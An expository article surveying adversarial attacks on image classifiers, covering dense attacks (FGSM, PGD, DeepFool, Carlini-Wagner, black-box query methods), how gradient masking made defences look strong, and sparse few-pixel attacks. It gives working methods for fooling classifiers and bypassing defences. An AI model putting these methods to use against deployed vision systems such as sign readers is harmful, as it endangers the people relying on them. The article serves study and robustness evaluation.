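# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: oversensitivity to tiny changes and over-reliance on few input features

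## Two ways to fool an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "golden retriever" or "stop sign". The best ones are neural networks, functions with a very large number of adjustable weights that engineers set by training the network on labelled pictures. These classifiers do well on ordinary photographs but can fail badly on photographs altered to fool them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these altered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation.

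An attacker can fool an image classifier in two ways. A dense attack changes most or all of the pixels by a small amount. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, shows a photograph of a golden retriever that a standard network labels correctly. After a perturbation too small for the eye to notice, the same network labels the dog a cabbage butterfly. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, or one region, by any amount. Higham also mentions that automated driving systems can misread stop signs as speed limit signs after someone adds a little graffiti. A person can see the graffiti but still reads the sign as "stop".

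One kind of attack exposes oversensitivity, in which a prediction changes although nothing relevant to a person has changed. The other exposes over-reliance, in which a prediction depends on such a small part of the available evidence that disturbing this part is enough to change the prediction. Relying on ten pixels is not a fault if the rest of the picture is blank, because those pixels are all the evidence available.

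*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines an adversarial example by three conditions. The altered image lies within a stated distance of the original, a person would give both images the same class, and the classifier is right about the original and wrong about the altered version. Without the second condition, an attacker could meet the definition by painting over the object in the image.

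### Pixels, scores and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, and a colour picture has three values per pixel. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Researchers often divide by 255, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest step is 1/255.

The output is a score for each class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. An attacker has to close this gap, so a prediction with a wide margin is harder to overturn, other things being equal. (They often aren't equal, as the example below shows.)

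Training also needs a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives a low score to the correct class. The gradient is how fast the score or the loss changes as each pixel changes. If the gradient of a score at some pixel is 0.002, brightening that pixel by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.0002. During training, engineers compute how the loss changes with each weight and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels so that the loss increases.

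*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) notes that a network's score is a complicated function of the image, but near any given image it is approximately linear, and the gradient gives the weight of each pixel. This is why much of the theory starts with linear classifiers, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values.

### How large is a change?

Researchers measure perturbations in three main ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any pixel. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the whole change: square the change at each pixel, add up the squares and take the root. The ℓ0 size is the number of pixels changed. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count as it was, but the notation has stuck.)

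The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, in one of these measures. A common choice is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which means the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the full scale. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128.

A budget means little without the measure it uses. Changing every pixel of the grey 10,000-pixel picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, an ℓ0 size of 10,000 and an ℓ2 size of 3.14. Turning six white pixels black instead gives an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, an ℓ0 size of 6 and an ℓ2 size of 2.45. The six black dots are the smaller change by Euclidean length (ℓ2), even though a person would spot them and not the other change. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points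 out that the ℓ2 budget must also grow with the square root of the number of pixels if the typical change per pixel is to stay the same.

None of these measures is a model of human vision. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the scale, because an 8-bit image discards them. This argument supports the smallest budgets, but not a budget of 8/255, which is eight times larger. At that size, the claim that nothing relevant has changed depends on what people notice, and the budget is a conventional stand-in for this.

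### Two classifiers with the same margin

This example uses two linear classifiers that label greyscale pictures of 10,000 pixels as "cat" or "dog". With only two classes, we can track one number for each classifier, the cat score minus the dog score, which is positive when the label is "cat". To keep the arithmetic simple, we measure each pixel from mid-grey, so black is -0.5 and white is 0.5.

Classifier A has 10,000 weights, one per pixel, each either +0.002 or −0.002. In its input image, every pixel differs from mid-grey by 0.025, in the direction that counts towards "cat". The margin is 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.025 = 0.5. Pixel values in a real photograph would vary widely, but the margin would still be 0.5 if their average shift from mid-grey towards "cat" were 0.025.

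Classifier B has only ten nonzero weights, each of size 0.1. In its picture, the ten pixels with those weights are fully black or fully white, whichever favours "cat", so each adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the margin. The total margin is again 0.5.

In a dense attack with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314), the attacker shifts every pixel by that amount in the direction that lowers the score. This lowers A's score by 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.0314, or about 0.63, which is more than the margin, so A's answer changes to "dog". The same attack lowers B's score by 10 × 0.1 × 0.0314, or about 0.03, and B's answer doesn't change.

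In a sparse attack on six pixels, the attacker reverses six of the ten pixels that B depends on, turning black to white and white to black. Each reversal lowers the score by 0.1, so the score falls by 0.6 and B's answer flips. Changing any six pixels lowers A's score by at most 6 × 0.002 = 0.012. Even if every pixel could change by the full range from black to white, the attacker would need to change 250 of them to use up A's margin.

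| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 10,000 of size 0.002 | 10 of size 0.1 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every pixel changed by 8/255 | score moves 0.63, answer flips | score moves 0.03 |
| Six pixels changed by any amount | score moves at most 0.012 | score moves 0.6, answer flips |
| ℓ2 size needed to use up the margin | 2.5 | 1.58 |

A linear score is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight, so a perturbation moves the score by the sum of each pixel's change times its weight. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. This dense attack moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker may change only k pixels, the best choice is the k pixels with the largest absolute weights. The score then moves by at most the pixel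 range times the sum of those k absolute weights, and by less if some of the pixels start at mid-grey, since they can move only half the range. With more than two classes, the same rule applies to the difference between the weights of the top two classes.

An attack's effect on the score matters only relative to the margin. Multiplying all of A's weights by ten would make both ten times as large, so the same attacks would succeed.

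Over-reliance is also a kind of sensitivity, because both classifiers respond to their pixels and an attacker exploits that response. A's sensitivity is spread thinly over the whole picture, so the attacker has to change many pixels slightly, while B's is concentrated in a few pixels, so large changes to those are enough. Measuring the change by its Euclidean length falls between these two cases. A change of length ε can then move the score by ε times the Euclidean length of the list of weights, and by this measure B is slightly more vulnerable than A.

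Experiments in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) support this. Researchers removed more and more weights from trained linear classifiers and attacked the pruned versions. The sparser classifiers tended to withstand ℓ∞ attacks better. The size of the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool them stayed about the same or shrank a little, until the pruning began to reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

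For sparse attacks the evidence comes from Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. Their attacker tries to get spam past a filter by adding or removing as few words as possible. Of the filters they compared, the one whose training pushed the weights towards equal size held up best. (They measure a sparse attack by the sum of the changes, not by the count, but for words that are either present or absent the two come to the same thing.)

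### How far the rule carries over to real networks

Real networks are not linear, so they follow the rule only approximately. The gradient takes the place of the weights, and it differs from image to image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that an ℓ∞ attack raises a network's loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, which is exact only in the limit of very small perturbations. In their experiments, the approximation held up well at the perturbation sizes attackers use.

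Other tests give the rule less support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks along the straight line from an image to its attacked version. The networks were not linear along that line, and they were less linear there than in random directions. The two results can both hold, since a function can bend many times and still end up near the value its initial slope predicted. But the rule should be treated only as a guide, and it is probably less reliable for sparse attacks, because a pixel that goes from black to white ends up far from the value at which the attacker measured the gradient.

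### Attribution maps and the word "feature"

Classifier B's weights show which pixels matter. Researchers use an attribution map for a network, which gives each pixel a number that estimates how much it contributed to the prediction. The simplest version, from Simonyan and colleagues, uses the size of the gradient at each pixel.

A gradient map can mislead, because the gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in an input, not how much that input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns the input no contribution, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

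Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a black picture. It adds up the gradients of the output F along the straight line from one to the other:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The pixel attributions sum to the difference between the classifier's output for the image and its output for the baseline. For a linear score with a mid-grey baseline, each attribution is weight times pixel value. Classifier A's map then has 10,000 entries of 0.00005, while B's has ten entries of 0.05 and zeros elsewhere. Both maps sum to 0.5. Researchers often measure how unevenly attribution is spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for A's map and close to 1 for B's.

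Maps like these are weaker evidence than they look. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that when a map seems wrong, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the network or with the method. One check is to alter the highlighted pixels and see whether the score drops, but it may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. The same doubt applies to any sparse attack offered as proof of over-reliance.

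Researchers in this area use "feature" in at least three senses. Sundararajan and colleagues use it to mean a single pixel value, as do Goodfellow and colleagues when they discuss the precision of images. "Input feature" is a clearer term for this. In many other papers, a feature is a function of many pixels that helps to predict the class, such as a measure of how furry the texture is. "Pattern" is a safer word for that.

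In the third sense, a feature is internal to the network and is best defined as a direction in its activations that stands for some property of the image. Szegedy and colleagues describe earlier work that treated the activation of a single hidden unit, one of the network's intermediate values, as a meaningful feature, but they found that random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret. A claim that robust networks "use fewer features" could be true in one of these three senses and false in the other two.

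### Training on attacked images

Standard training uses ordinary images. Adversarial training uses images that the training program attacks afresh at each step, so that the attacks keep up with the changing weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

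Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the perturbation and L is the loss. S is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those with an ℓ∞ size of at most 8/255. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses the best perturbation that a particular attack finds.

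Researchers report both clean accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits against a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. This raised robust accuracy under that attack from 10.6% to 82.1%, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%. A stronger attack with the same budget can lower robust accuracy, so Mądry and colleagues train against an attack of many steps.

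For a linear classifier, the worst ℓ∞ attack reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training lowers the loss by keeping this sum small relative to the margin. In the two-classifier example, an attack with ε = 8/255 reduces classifier A's margin by 0.63 and classifier B's by 0.03. B is much better by this standard, but the formula doesn't account for how few pixels B relies on.

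Demontis and colleagues give the general result behind this. The penalty on the weights that matches an ℓ∞ attacker is the sum of their absolute values, which drives many weights to zero. The penalty that matches their sparse attacker is the size of the largest weight, which evens the weights out. The two defences therefore conflict in a linear classifier. A deep network has more freedom because its gradient can differ from one image to the next, so experiments are needed to find out whether it has the same conflict.

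## Attacks that change every pixel slightly

Researchers first computed attacks of this kind in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied the problem as one of computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper they later posted online. Their main target was a filter for malicious PDF files, but they also tried the method on pictures. They trained a linear classifier on 100 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, to tell a 3 from a 7. Then they followed the gradient to change a 3 in small steps, limiting the total change to 5,000 grey levels, or about six per pixel if spread evenly. The classifier soon labelled the picture a 7, although it looked very little like one.

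Szegedy and colleagues turned to deep networks and asked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they wanted the perturbation r that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

This is hard to solve directly, because the label jumps from one class to another and a search has no slope to follow. They therefore minimised c times the size of r plus the loss for the label l. The constant c sets how much weight size gets relative to loss, and they tried different values until the result had the label they wanted. They ran the search with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation routine.

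"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported finding an adversarial example for every image tried, on every network studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two steps on the 0 to 255 scale. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while computed perturbations about one sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

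### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, which they derived from their view that networks behave almost linearly, so that many tiny changes add up:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at every pixel, throws away its size and keeps its sign. Each pixel then moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. Here is the step on four pixels, with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and made-up gradients:

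| Original value | Gradient of the loss, per grey level | Change | New value | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.004 | +8 | 128 | 0.032 |
| 200 | −0.001 | −8 | 192 | 0.008 |
| 30 | +0.0005 | +8 | 38 | 0.004 |
| 252 | +0.002 | +3 | 255 | 0.006 |

The last pixel would have gone to 260, but 8-bit images only allow values up to 255, so the attack clips it to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this step. Changing these four pixels raises the loss by an estimated 0.05, and a real picture has many thousands of pixels. The same review mentions a variant that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. In this example, that variant would move the first pixel eight times as far as the third.

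The attack works because it chooses the sign of each pixel's change to raise the loss. If the signs were random, some changes would raise the loss and others would lower it, and on average the effects would cancel. Training on random noise is a poor defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and the gradient-sign attack still fooled it on 86.2% of images.

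On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their attack with ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%. The network gave its answers on these images an average probability of about 97%. They also fooled GoogLeNet, a much larger network for ordinary photographs, by changing pixel values by the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, one step is

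$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is clipping. Suppose a pixel starts at 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and its gradient is positive for three steps and negative for the next four. The pixel rises to 126, then falls to 118. The one-step attack would have set it to 128.

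PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it several times from different starts and keep the result that most harms the classifier. Extra steps and restarts both strengthen the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary images, 56.1% under the gradient-sign attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Their digit network was 95.6% accurate under the gradient-sign attack and 89.3% accurate under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

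Networks trained against the one-step attack with a large perturbation budget learned to resist the narrow set of images that attack produces, but had no robustness to PGD.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but Mądry and colleagues offered indirect evidence that it comes close. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, even though the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They conceded that rare, much worse perturbations might exist that gradient steps don't reach. The experiment can't rule this out, because every run relied on gradients.

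### The shortest way across the boundary: DeepFool

The gradient-sign method and PGD take a budget and look for the most damage within it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, asked the opposite question, namely how small a perturbation can be and still change the label. With two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where the sign of f gives the class, the exact answer is

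$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

This is the straight line from the image to the decision boundary, the set of images where the score is zero. Its length is the margin divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, which gives the earlier figures of 2.5 for classifier A and 1.58 for classifier B.

For a network, DeepFool approximates the score as linear around the current image, with the gradient in place of w, and moves the image to where the boundary would then be. The real boundary is usually somewhere else, so the algorithm recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. Since this process can stop exactly on the boundary, DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

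With many classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and moves the image toward the nearest boundary. The nearest class may not have the second-highest score. Suppose the "dog" score is 1 higher than the "cat" score and 2 higher than the "wolf" score, but the gradient of the dog-wolf gap has length 4 and that of the dog-cat gap has length 1. Dividing each gap by the length of its gradient puts the wolf boundary 0.5 away and the cat boundary 1 away, so DeepFool moves the image toward "wolf".

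On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the Euclidean length of the image, against 4.7% for the gradient-sign method. The comparison is rather unfair to the gradient-sign method, which aims for a small ℓ∞ size, not a small Euclidean length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran it with a single ε, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, though many of those images needed less. The comparison with the L-BFGS search is fairer, since both methods minimise Euclidean length. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two found perturbations of nearly the same size (2.3% and 2.4%), but DeepFool took about a second per image and L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds.

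### A better objective: the Carlini-Wagner attack

DeepFool is untargeted, which means that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, like the cabbage butterfly in Higham's example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed and looked for a better way to solve it. Their ℓ2 attack with target class t minimises

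$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Z stands for the network's raw scores, before the last step turns them into probabilities. The second term measures how far the target class's score is below the highest other score. If the highest other score is 7 and the target's is 3, the term is 4, and the search tries to reduce it. With κ = 0, the term becomes zero as soon as the two scores are equal, and from then on only the size of δ counts. With a larger κ, the target's score must exceed the others by a clear margin, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident mistake.

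Clipping can stall the search, because a pixel that has passed the limit no longer changes with small adjustments. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searching over w. Also to make the search reliable, they use bisection to look for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds.

Of the seven objectives compared, the best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which most earlier attacks had used.

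On Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, their ℓ2 attack needed perturbations about a third as long as DeepFool's. Their ℓ∞ attack always reached its target. Its largest change to any pixel averaged 0.004 (one step on the 8-bit scale) when the target was the easiest wrong class and 0.01 (two and a half steps) when it was the least likely one. The gradient-sign method reached a randomly chosen target only 2% of the time. Their ℓ2 attack was 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

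### One perturbation for many images

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed once, that fools the network when added to most images.

A linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so the same pattern of changes is the best attack on every image in a class. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. The best attack on every 3 adds or subtracts ε at each pixel in a fixed pattern, and the best attack on every 7 is that pattern reversed. With ε = 0.25, these two patterns raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

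In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so a universal perturbation has to exploit directions that many images share. An attacker can find one by going through a collection of images and updating a pattern v. Whenever v fails to fool the network on an image, the attacker computes the smallest extra change that would, for instance with DeepFool, adds it to v and shrinks the result back into the budget. After enough passes, v fools the network on most of the collection and also on new images. Higham notes that the same pattern can fool different networks. An attacker who has such a pattern doesn't need to compute anything at the time of the attack or see the image first.

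### Attacking without the weights

The methods above need gradients, and computing gradients exactly requires the network's weights. The setting in which the attacker has those weights is called white-box. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and see the network's outputs, but can still attack it in three ways.

The first is transfer, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and submits the resulting images to the real target. Biggio and colleagues used transfer against their PDF filter in 2013. They labelled 100 files by querying the target, trained a substitute on those labels, and evaded the target only slightly less often than with full access. *Wild Patterns* (2017) points out that transfer also works on classifiers that have no gradient, such as decision trees.

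How often an attack transfers depends on how similar the two models are and how large the perturbation is. The table gives the target model's error rates. The networks of Szegedy and colleagues and of Goodfellow and colleagues classify digits, and those of Mądry and colleagues classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Source of the figure | Attack computed on | Target model | Target's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
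| Szegedy and colleagues, smallest perturbation | standard network | different design, same training images | 26.2% |
| Szegedy and colleagues, smallest perturbation | standard network | same design, different training images | 5.9% |
| Szegedy and colleagues, enlarged perturbation | standard network | different design, same training images | 98% |
| Szegedy and colleagues, enlarged perturbation | standard network | same design, different training images | 43% |
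| Goodfellow and colleagues, ε = 0.25 | standard network | adversarially trained network | 19.6% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, ε = 0.25 | adversarially trained network | standard network | 40.9% |
| Mądry and colleagues, ε = 8/255 | standard network | adversarially trained network | 14.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, ε = 8/255 | second adversarially trained network | adversarially trained network | 35.8% |

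When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates rose steeply. Random noise of the larger size caused error rates under 3%, so size alone doesn't explain the rise. A perturbation that only just crosses one network's boundary often doesn't cross another's, so an attacker who relies on transfer should use a larger perturbation than the first network requires.

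Adversarial training blocks most transfer from standard networks. The 14.0% error rate in the table is barely above the same network's 12.7% error rate on ordinary images. An attacker who trains a robust substitute does much better, but still worse than one who has the target's weights and can cause a 50% error rate with seven-step PGD. These rates come from work between 2013 and 2017 on small networks and small images. They show that attacks transfer and which way the rate varies, but not what rates an attacker would get on today's large vision models.

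If the target returns scores, the attacker can skip the substitute and estimate the gradient. Higham describes the basic method, finite differences, in which the attacker brightens one pixel by 0.01 and measures how the score changes. If it rises from 0.700 to 0.702, the gradient at that pixel is about 0.2. For a grey picture of 10,000 pixels this takes 10,001 queries per gradient, and a 20-step attack needs about 200,000. Attackers reduce the number of queries by changing many pixels at once in a random pattern, measuring the slope along that pattern and averaging over multiple patterns. The estimate is rougher, but an attack that uses only the gradient's signs can tolerate a lot of error.

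Some services return only the label, which tiny changes to an image usually leave the same. The attacker therefore starts from an image that the classifier labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of a butterfly when the original shows a dog. The attacker repeatedly halves the straight line between the two pictures to find where the label switches. Ten queries locate this point to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then tries small random sideways moves, each followed by a small move towards the dog picture, and keeps those that leave the label wrong. The picture gradually becomes more like the dog, while the classifier still labels it "butterfly".

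### How weak attacks made defences look strong

A failed attack is little evidence that a network is secure, because the fault may lie in the attack. Biggio and colleagues met this problem in 2013, when neural networks seemed much harder to evade than other classifiers in their tests. The networks' output was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless files, the attack was able to continue.

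Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them. A defence can mask gradients without its designers intending it, and it will then appear very strong in tests.

Defensive distillation was the best-known case. It trains a second network to imitate the probabilities a first network gives. During training, it divides the raw scores by a large constant, such as 100, but the network skips this division in use. In early tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

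Carlini and Wagner found that without the division, the scores come out about a hundred times larger. (Their average total size in the test was 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network.) With such large gaps between the scores, the probability of the predicted class is practically 1, and computer arithmetic rounds the others to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attacks had no gradient to follow. The boundary had hardly moved, so the network was no better protected than classifier A was when all its weights were enlarged. Dividing the scores by 100 again made the L-BFGS attack work, but not the gradient-sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

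Their own attack avoids the problem by using the raw scores, and it succeeded on every image they tried. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but both are tiny. They also tested an attack that needs no gradient from the distilled network. They used a large κ to compute high-confidence examples on an ordinary network, and these fooled the distilled network too.

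Other defences mask the gradient by first passing the image through a step with no useful slope. One example is rounding each pixel to one of a few grey levels, since a slightly brighter pixel nearly always rounds to the same level. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past such defences in 2018. Their attack keeps the rounding when it computes the network's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. The simplest version treats the rounding as if it had changed nothing. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) notes that this is essentially the shortcut engineers already used to train networks with low-precision weights.

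Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is a simple check for masking. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. If it does, the white-box attack is broken and the reported robustness is too high. The network of Mądry and colleagues passes this check, because seven-step PGD reduces its accuracy to 50.0% when it uses the network's own weights and only to 64.2% when it is transferred from another network.

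Defenders still had to choose and tune the attacks they tested against, and they had little reason to tune them well. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a loss that stays the same when all the scores grow by a common factor, so scaling up the scores, as defensive distillation does, has no effect on it. The third, like DeepFool, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary. The fourth uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that lower the score of the correct class. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

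AutoAttack became the standard test because it runs the same set of attacks on every defence. Like every attack, it gives only an upper limit on robustness, and a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence. A defence with an unusual design therefore also needs an attack written for it.

### Where "imperceptible" is an assumption

These attacks keep the perturbation small in some norm, and papers often call it imperceptible. In earlier work, Biggio and colleagues used the distance between the original and modified inputs to represent the attacker's effort, such as the number of keywords added to a file. Researchers working with images later also used it as a measure of what people notice.

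The claim that the changes are invisible holds for changes of about one step in 255, which were enough for Carlini and Wagner to fool a network. The usual limits for images of digits are much larger. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, which is nearly a third of the range from black to white, and anyone can see a change that large. Goodfellow and colleagues defend their limit by pointing out that people can still read the digits. That is a reasonable argument that the class hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that the change is invisible.

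With a large enough budget, an attacker can produce images that people can't classify either. Mądry and colleagues measured their digit network's accuracy under perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 4.5 and remarked that some of the resulting images could confuse a person. They also criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Once ε reaches 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so neither a person nor a network could tell them apart, and the 70% accuracy shows that the paper's attack was weak.

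A norm also doesn't account for where a change falls. The same perturbation of 8/255 may show up as grain in a clear sky and disappear in grass. Conversely, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but changes pixel values at every sharp edge by far more than 8/255. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly, and they used the three common ones mainly because earlier work had.

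## Attacks that change a few decisive pixels or regions

A sparse attacker has to choose which pixels to change and what values to give them. Trying every combination is impractical even for a small image, since there are more than 10²² ways to choose ten pixels from a 28 by 28 image of a digit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes every few-pixel attack as a local search over both choices. The attacker makes a small change to the set of pixels or their values, keeps it if it helps, and tries again. The attacks differ mainly in how they pick the next change to try.

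### Ranking pixels by gradient: the saliency-map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, let the gradient pick. Their attack is targeted, with t as the chosen wrong label. For each pixel i, the attacker computes how fast the score of class t rises as the pixel brightens (α) and how fast the sum of all the other scores rises (β). A useful pixel raises the target and lowers the rest, so the ranking is

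$$S_i = \begin{cases} \alpha_i\,|\beta_i| & \text{if } \alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta_i < 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker turns the best pixel fully white, recomputes the gradients on the new picture, and repeats until the network gives the label t or the budget runs out.

Very few pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues ranked pairs of pixels instead, adding the two α values together and doing the same for β. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, which fails because β is slightly positive. Another has α = −0.5 and β = −6, which fails because α is negative. The pair has α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so it passes, with a score of about 26.6.

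The attack was tested on LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. For each of 30,000 digits, it tried to make LeNet give each of the nine wrong labels, changing at most 14.5% of the 784 pixels. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, and the successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average, or about 4% of the image. Each took less than a second.

The method scales badly with image size. At every step, it must rank about 307,000 pairs of pixels for an image of a digit and about 1.26 billion for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels.

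### One pixel, found by trial and error

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack that changes a single pixel. The attacker needs only the probabilities that the network returns, not its gradients. Each candidate attack is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values.

The search uses differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates at once. It starts with 400 random candidates and runs for up to 100 rounds. In each round it makes 400 new candidates, each by adding half the difference between two existing candidates to a third. A new candidate replaces its parent only if it works better, for example if it gives the wrong class a higher probability. On average, the search needed between 12,400 and 25,600 queries per image, depending on the network.

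The abstract gives a success rate of 68% on CIFAR-10, but this figure comes from a version of the test set on the competition site Kaggle, in which some pictures are blurred, rotated or already contain a few bad pixels. On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, and changing one pixel changed the label on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of them for the three networks tested. These figures are better to quote, although the search was also shorter in that experiment. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also counts a success only where the network was originally correct.

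Su and colleagues also tried random colours at random pixels, using the Kaggle images. The results differed a lot between networks:

| Network | Evolutionary search | Random pixels and colours |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% |

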